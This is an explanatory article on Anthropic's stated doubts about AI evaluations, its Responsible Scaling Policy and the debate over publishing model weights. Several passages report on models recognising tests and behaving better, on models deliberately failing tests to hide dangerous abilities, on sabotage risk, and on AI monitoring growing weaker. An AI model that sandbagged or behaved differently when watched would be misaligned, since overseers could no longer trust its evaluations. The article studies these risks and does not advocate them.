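# Anthropic's public views on the reliability of AI evaluations and on releasing model weights

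## Evaluations, model weights and Anthropic's part in the debate

Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models and sells access to them, has said since 2023 that tests of AI systems are hard to build and easy to misread. It also holds that publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of a sufficiently dangerous model is an irreversible mistake, and it wants to use tests to identify which models are that dangerous. Anthropic would therefore base a serious decision on tests in which it has only limited confidence.

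Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Its shares first traded on 19 November 2026, and it ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Its business depends on closed models. Anthropic keeps the weights, and customers pay to send requests to its servers. OpenAI and Google depend on the same business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

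Dario Amodei, the chief executive, trained in physics and then biology, and was vice-president of research at OpenAI before leaving amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026). Jack Clark, another founder, ran public policy for more than five years, The Verge reported in March 2026. He then took the new post of Head of Public Benefit, and Anthropic gave the policy team to Sarah Heck. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) still listed Clark under the new title in September. In that post he also leads the Anthropic Institute, a research group that absorbed the company's Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.

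Anthropic sets out its rules for acting on test results in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that it first published in September 2023. The RSP sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards against misuse or theft of a model. It groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

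### Evaluations and elicitation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers mark the same way for every model. HLE-Diamond, for example, is a set of 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026 the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on it, 68%. Buyers can use these scores to choose between products, but the scores are little help in judging whether a model could talk an amateur through making a pathogen.

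A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which Clark co-wrote, gave an early and full account of the idea. The paper covers damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nine abilities to look for, including finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to build weapons, manipulating people and copying oneself to other computers. As a deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb, it recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. The paper leaves the question of whether a model is inclined to do harm to separate "alignment evaluations".

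Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a Stanford project had run Anthropic's models through its general benchmarks. It also wrote that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested the models for dangerous capabilities, checking whether they could accumulate resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down.

A benchmark score that is slightly too low does limited damage, because all the models were given the same test. The same error can be serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is meant to show what a determined person could eventually get out of the model. The reliability of such an evaluation therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform at the limit of its ability during a test. Testers can reword their instructions, let the model reason for longer, connect it to tools, or write software that lets it work through a task in many steps.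 They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further to change its behaviour.

These choices have a large effect. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort with the same weights, though maximum effort costs about ten times as much per task. A tester who tried only low effort would place Opus 5.5 just below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much less capable model that scores 36 at maximum effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a finding by the research nonprofit METR that, on certain tasks requiring a model to act over many steps, differences in elicitation affected results more than differences between successive versions of a model. The audit concludes that a claim about what a model can do, made without describing the elicitation,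 is only a claim about one test set-up.

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that does the dangerous thing has the ability, but a failure can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough, and they cannot tell which from the score alone. Testers can reduce this doubt by trying at least as hard as an attacker would. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the developer to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave this commitment 75% rather than full marks, partly because the developer never specified what resources it assumed those attackers had. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test behind a reassuring result was.

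### What the holder of the weights can do

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model's responses fit the developer's goals. Nearly all the money and skill spent on training goes into producing these weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, requested public comment on the subject. NTIA (2024) explained that anyone who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch and can more easily fine-tune it or adapt it to other purposes, potentially removing its safeguards.

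An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. A closed model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep records, ban accounts, quickly fix a fault for all users or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which its holder can run in private for as long as the hardware lasts.

Fine-tuning matters most here because many safeguards come from training. A model that refuses to write malicious code usually does so because its developer trained it to refuse, and further training can undo that. An alignment evaluation of an open-weight model therefore describes the model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights may change it. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but they can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

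People often call open-weight models "open source", which is inaccurate. Open-source software comes with source code that programmers can study and use to rebuild it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would include the training code and an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Mozilla also cites a fully open release, by a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code together. The lack of training code and data is a serious loss for researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does. The argument over release is about weights because they are enough to run and alter a model, so someone who wants to misuse it hardly needs the rest.

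### Open-weight models in late 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. It came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and its debut "rattled Silicon Valley", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October, at first only as a paid service. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were published in early November on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Until then, customers could use the model but nobody outside the company could check its published results, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Maier also noted that the launch announcement, unusually, described how Moonshot had measured the model's ability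 to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and had deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, according to the best current estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, matching the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the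 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. These figures compare only public releases, and Raschka cautions that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete, estimates about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

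Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind the leading model within days because the test changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when it appeared, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On 27 October the company replaced its index with a new version that gives most of the weight to private questions or held-out answers. K3.1 Pro now scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58, so the gap grew from three points to twelve although neither model had changed. One plausible reason is that public questions get into training data and inflate scores. However, the new index also contains different tasks, so secrecy cannot fully explain the change. The gap also varies by subject. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 63% for the leader, but it came first of all the models measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0,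 which tests coding agents on practical tasks, with 67%.

General scores are a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, scored only 32 on the new index, well below even Claude Haiku 5.5. Yet a report of 29 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM-5.3 could write working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model's rank gave no sign of this ability, and it took a targeted test to find it.

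### The question at issue

A developer about to publish a model's weights, or a government that might forbid it, needs to judge how dangerous the model is. Before release there is no record of real use, so they have to rely mainly on evaluations. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk "should emerge from testing". But the company had warned in October 2023 that robust and reliable evaluations are difficult to build.

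A developer can accept some uncertainty about a closed model. Shevlane and colleagues did not expect testing before release to catch everything. They recommended that developers widen access in stages, watch how people use the model, run new evaluations in response, and adjust or end the deployment if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer adjust or end the deployment, and it cannot see much of the model's use because people run private copies. Later evaluations can still inform people about a published model, as the Firefox result did, but the developer has to rely more on the tests it runs before release.

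Testers also have to anticipate how other people will try to elicit capabilities from a model. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can keep trying new tools, prompts and rounds of fine-tuning for years, while the testers had perhaps a few weeks. A result that was accurate at the time may understate what the same weights can do later.

If developers refuse to release a model whenever doubt remains, they will sometimes withhold a harmless one that businesses and researchers would have used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. For model weights, the question is how much confidence in a negative test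 result should be enough to publish, and whether any current evaluation can provide it.

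## Why Anthropic says evaluations are hard to rely on

Anthropic first set out its doubts at length in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, published on 4 October 2023, two weeks after the RSP. Deep Ganguli, Nicholas Schiefer, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark drew on experience of testing Claude to write it, and most of their complaints are practical.

Anthropic begins with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, history and law. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Some questions had a wrong answer key or no right answer, and others had probably appeared in models' training data. Companies also ran the test differently, with some letting the model reason step by step before answering, which raises the score. A gap of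 a few points between two companies' models might therefore reflect only how each company ran the test.

Anthropic had a more serious problem with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that gives a score from -1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Anthropic spent months comparing it with alternatives, and one of its best engineers needed a full week to get it running. Some models then scored 0, which the team took as progress until one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, so the score did not measure bias, even though the team had calculated it correctly.

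Outside testers had other problems. Stanford's HELM project gave every company's models the same style of prompt to keep the comparison fair. Anthropic had trained Claude to expect a particular conversation format, and without it Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic responses, so HELM's results misrepresented it. The Alignment Research Center kept the details of its audit from Anthropic to protect the audit's integrity. When Anthropic's staff read the final report, they realised that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour, because AI companies have most of the expertise in elicitation. Auditors may therefore underestimate a model unless they accept the company's help, which makes them somewhat less independent.

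Tests for national security risks were the least settled. The post calls red teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, "more art than science". Some of that work requires people with security clearances, who may be unable to tell the developer what they found.

Anthropic asked governments to fund research into repeatable evaluations, and to prefer one good evaluation to ten weaker ones. It also wanted public money for software that would make existing tests easy to run, a larger budget for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a public leaderboard for model safety. Finally, it asked for legal protection for companies that test models for weapons-related risks, since a model's output might be controlled information. Anthropic wrote that effective AI governance depends on being able to evaluate models meaningfully, and it did not suggest relying less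 on evaluations.

### From fixed tests to arguments

In its first RSP, Anthropic specified the evaluations in advance and promised a "6x buffer", a safety margin, measured in further scaling, between its current models and each capability threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement for an affirmative case, meaning a reasoned argument that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" for confident predictions of how large it should be.

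On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still lists four ways it fell short of version 1.0, all disclosed that same month. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, though one reading of the rules required an update. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer.

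Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, and the company said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. The missing techniques matter more, because Anthropic had named step-by-step reasoning a year earlier as a method known to raise benchmark scores, yet its own tests for dangerous capabilities did not use it. Anthropic believed the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low. It also admitted that it had used "rough predictions" instead of the buffer, since nobody knew how to calculate one with confidence.

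### Ruling danger out

Since a failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, ruling danger out takes an argument as well as test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides that argument into four parts:

- **Threats:** Anthropic had to identify the main ways in which someone could use the model to cause catastrophe.
- **Evaluations:** It had to produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a failure did not come from a badly designed test.
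- **Elicitation:** Its researchers had to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would, using versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities.
- **Forecasting:** They had to estimate informally how far further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests.

Anthropic conceded that it was "very difficult" to estimate how much someone might improve a modified or stolen copy of a model in the months after testing.

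If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. Inconclusive tests are still usable under this rule because they lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and responses) and tighter security around the model's weights.

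Anthropic could take this kind of precaution because it kept control of the model. ASL-3 also required expert testers to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that this requirement might be "difficult or impossible" to meet once a model's weights were public, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model may therefore only be able to choose whether to publish the weights.

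Biology became the clearest case of lasting doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Claude models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, since a model can answer biology questions without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory. It called the results ambiguous and gave no figures. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish, so even a clear result would have described an outdated model.

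Anthropic has since settled the question of the lower biology threshold, but it has similar doubts about the higher one. In September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

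### Version 3.0 and the problem of enforcement

The zone of ambiguity also weakened Anthropic's case to other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has little to persuade them with. Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one of three reasons for rewriting the RSP in February 2026. The others were a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements at the higher safety levels that no company could easily meet alone.

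Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of competitors from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It also introduced Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe.

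Such a policy is harder to enforce. Version 1.0 set a deadline for testing, so Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had tested three days late. Whether an argument is "strong" is less clear-cut, and under version 3.4 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance, requests it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

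Anthropic acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to judge developers' arguments, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing as one of five principles for legislation.

Two arguments support the looser wording. The first is that a fixed test can be wrong, so a company that follows it faithfully may still miss a danger. Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. This second argument is a reason to stop promising safeguards unilaterally, but it does not explain why the thresholds should be harder to check. The case for vaguer thresholds therefore depends on the state of the science.

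### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI research has been the most difficult to define. Version 2.2 set its first level at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours could not do that job, so weaker models were easy to rule out. This test no longer helps once models can do such tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

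Version 3.4 counts the threshold as met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring a year's improvement. If developers in a normal year used three times as much computing power and made their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain would be 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9 = 81.

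In April 2026, Anthropic revised this definition to clarify that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. In July, it revised the definition again to exclude cases where AI tools speed up research but overall progress holds steady or slows. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In June 2026, the outside tester METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not find one without harder tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

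In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data by then, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept confidential was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the public version cannot judge it.

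On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and how fast it was progressing, not on the behaviour of its existing models. A day earlier, the company had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the definition covers both expected and observed progress. But a forecast, not a test result, decided one of the most important questions under the RSP. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep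 up.

### Models that recognise a test

The 2023 post contains little about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an alignment evaluation will make it look safer than it is. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by failing a test on purpose. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness might be more common.

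Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to all users. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness with interpretability tools, which give a partial view of a model's internal processing. An investigator with these tools reviewed transcripts from automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested appeared to have shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

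These figures come from the system card as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for measuring how often awareness occurs while offering little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour. Readers cannot correct the safety results for awareness unless they know whether it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, and by how much.

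Monitoring a model in use could catch some of what the tests miss. A common method is to have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

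In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140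 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902), which should have made it the stronger model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by arranging training or formatting the evaluation differently, much as relabelling the answer options could shift an MMLU score in 2023. His third is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

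He would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to the dangers that worry Anthropic, but harder to measure. Two weeks earlier, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

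## Anthropic's argument about open weights and the objections to it

Anthropic's case for caution about open weights has four steps:

1. Some future AI models could help people cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and cut off users.
3. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them, and the developer can never recall them.
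4. A dangerous model is therefore riskier when its weights are open.

The conclusion applies only to dangerous models, and the argument doesn't include a way to tell which models those are. Critics mostly accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they dispute how much a release adds to existing danger and argue that openness also makes people safer.

### Statements from 2023 to 2025

Amodei gave an early version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, which require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected that models might supply all of them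 within two to three years. He warned that bad actors could then build such a model, steal one, or repurpose a powerful open-source one.

Amodei was more guarded when open source came up at the hearing itself. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, records him saying that the open models released so far carried "relatively limited" risks and that he was not sure he objected to them. He did object to the trend towards larger ones, which he called "a very dangerous path". He said a company that runs its own model can alter it or revoke a user's access, but after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". He acknowledged that developers might find ways to make guardrails harder to remove, and wanted the advocates of open release to solve that problem.

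Earlier in the hearing, Amodei had predicted that testers would at least once wrongly judge a model safe, so he wanted a way to recall or modify models after release. He was speaking about AI models in general, but developers can't do this once weights are published, so his doubts about testing are a stronger argument against open release than against closed release.

Anthropic took a milder position in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It judged "the vast majority of AI systems today (perhaps even all of them)" safe to publish and expected the same of most future systems. It also said that open systems have long improved security because more people can look for their weaknesses. It worried about the most advanced models, but called the question of whether they would become dangerous "a key and unresolved point". If they did, Anthropic argued, anyone publishing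 the weights of a model capable of serious misuse would have to train it to resist that misuse and ensure that fine-tuning could not undo the training. Anthropic admitted that it was "not an impartial actor", since it mainly sells closed models, and said that outside bodies should decide which uses were unacceptable.

Jack Clark, who ran the policy team when it published that post, has said far less about open weights than Amodei has.

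In mid-2025 Amodei called open source "a red herring". According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he had been asked whether customers might replace Anthropic's models with free ones, and he said he cared only whether a rival model was good, since somebody has to pay to run even a free one. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint much the same. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, presented the "red herring" remark as a contribution to the wider debate about open-source AI, but Amodei was talking about competition, and he did not withdraw his warnings about safety in either remark.

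He said in both interviews that programmers can read open-source software and improve it piece by piece, but that nobody can yet look at a model's weights and understand what the model is doing. This difference matters for safety, and it means the benefits of open-source software may only partly carry over to AI.

### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter, coordinated by Microsoft, defending open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories. According to Axios, Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed. This left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website.

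He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He rejected a ban because it would not prevent either of two "nightmare scenarios".

In the scenario that worries Amodei most, an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government already holds the weights of its own models, so publishing them makes no difference to this threat. Amodei suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry.

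His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and release is permanent. But a ban on use by American businesses would not affect the likely attackers, who are not legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that the ban would protect companies like his from competition.

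Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips and limits on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) to keep authoritarian countries from taking the lead in AI. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, and China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei concluded that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. Distillation partly makes up for a chip shortage because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them. Both measures affect how a company trains a model, so they work the same way whether or not the company later publishes the weights.

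Kimi K3 may be an example of both problems. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to Nvidia chips covered by export controls.

Amodei's measures would still affect the supply of open-weight models, because many of the strongest come from China. If Chinese companies had fewer chips and could not distil American models, they would probably release weaker models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that advocates of open models also fear that treating distillation as theft would restrict models that companies had developed independently. Amodei wants to target only "industrial-scale" operations, but the effect would depend on how regulators defined that term.

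Amodei's claim that openness is irrelevant to the first scenario is also too broad. It holds for models that China trains, but if an American company published the weights of a leading model, the Chinese army could download them. That would save China some of the computing power that Amodei wants to withhold, though it would not put China ahead, since the United States would have the same model. He recognized this risk in his 2023 testimony, which listed "uncontrolled release" beside theft as a way for trained models to escape the American supply chain.

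### Attackers and defenders

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues that openness is one of the most important paths to safety. If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. A large community can also study open models, test them and develop safeguards. The letter adds that closed models can be broken into or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

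Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". For example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would then need years to make and distribute a vaccine, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

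The biological example is persuasive because defenders with the same model would still need time to run trials, manufacture doses and reach the public. It is weaker as a general reply, since the letter's point about defenders concerns cybersecurity, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Even there, attackers can exploit the time between publishing a fix and installing it, as GLM-5.3 did with its Firefox exploits. Amodei offered no measurements for either field and wrote that pre-release testing should settle the matter.

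Defenders need capable models, but not necessarily public weights. A closed developer could give hospitals or software maintainers special access, but it would have to decide who qualified, and small organisations might not. Researchers have a stronger need for the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", partly because researchers can modify and study open models more freely.

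The letter is right that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that a determined attacker may get past the company's safeguards, which leave the dangerous knowledge inside the model. If somebody stole the weights, Anthropic would lose the same control that an open-weight developer gives up. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can respond to misuse after noticing it, which is much more valuable against repeated or growing misuse than against a single catastrophic attack.

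### Concentration of power

The letter also warns that a few closed models would give a few companies control of critical technology, and that there would be few alternatives if one failed. The investor David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei considered the most advanced AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize" (reported in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

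Sacks wrote this after an August post in which Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the computing power that AI requires. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei argued that open weights merely shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He also said that institutions such as courts can spread power, and wanted rules that limit the leading AI companies while leaving "room for open-weights models".

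Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, so he is right that publishing it did not let everyone use it equally. But many cloud companies can host it, and none of them can cut off everyone else's access. A closed model offers no such protection. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the British government later began to assess the effects of losing the best American models, Kahn reported. Courts and regulators might restrain Anthropic, but they would not necessarily help a foreign customer whose access the US government had cut off.

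The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario?* claimed that Amodei would effectively send open-source models to "software jail". This misstates his position, since he opposes a ban and would leave less capable models alone. The claim could still be true of the most capable open models if the tests were too strict for any of them to pass.

### Marginal risk

An academic objection concerns the first and last steps of Anthropic's argument. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little if a search engine or an existing model does it equally well. The paper asks researchers to specify the threat, establish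 the existing risk and defences, and then show how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

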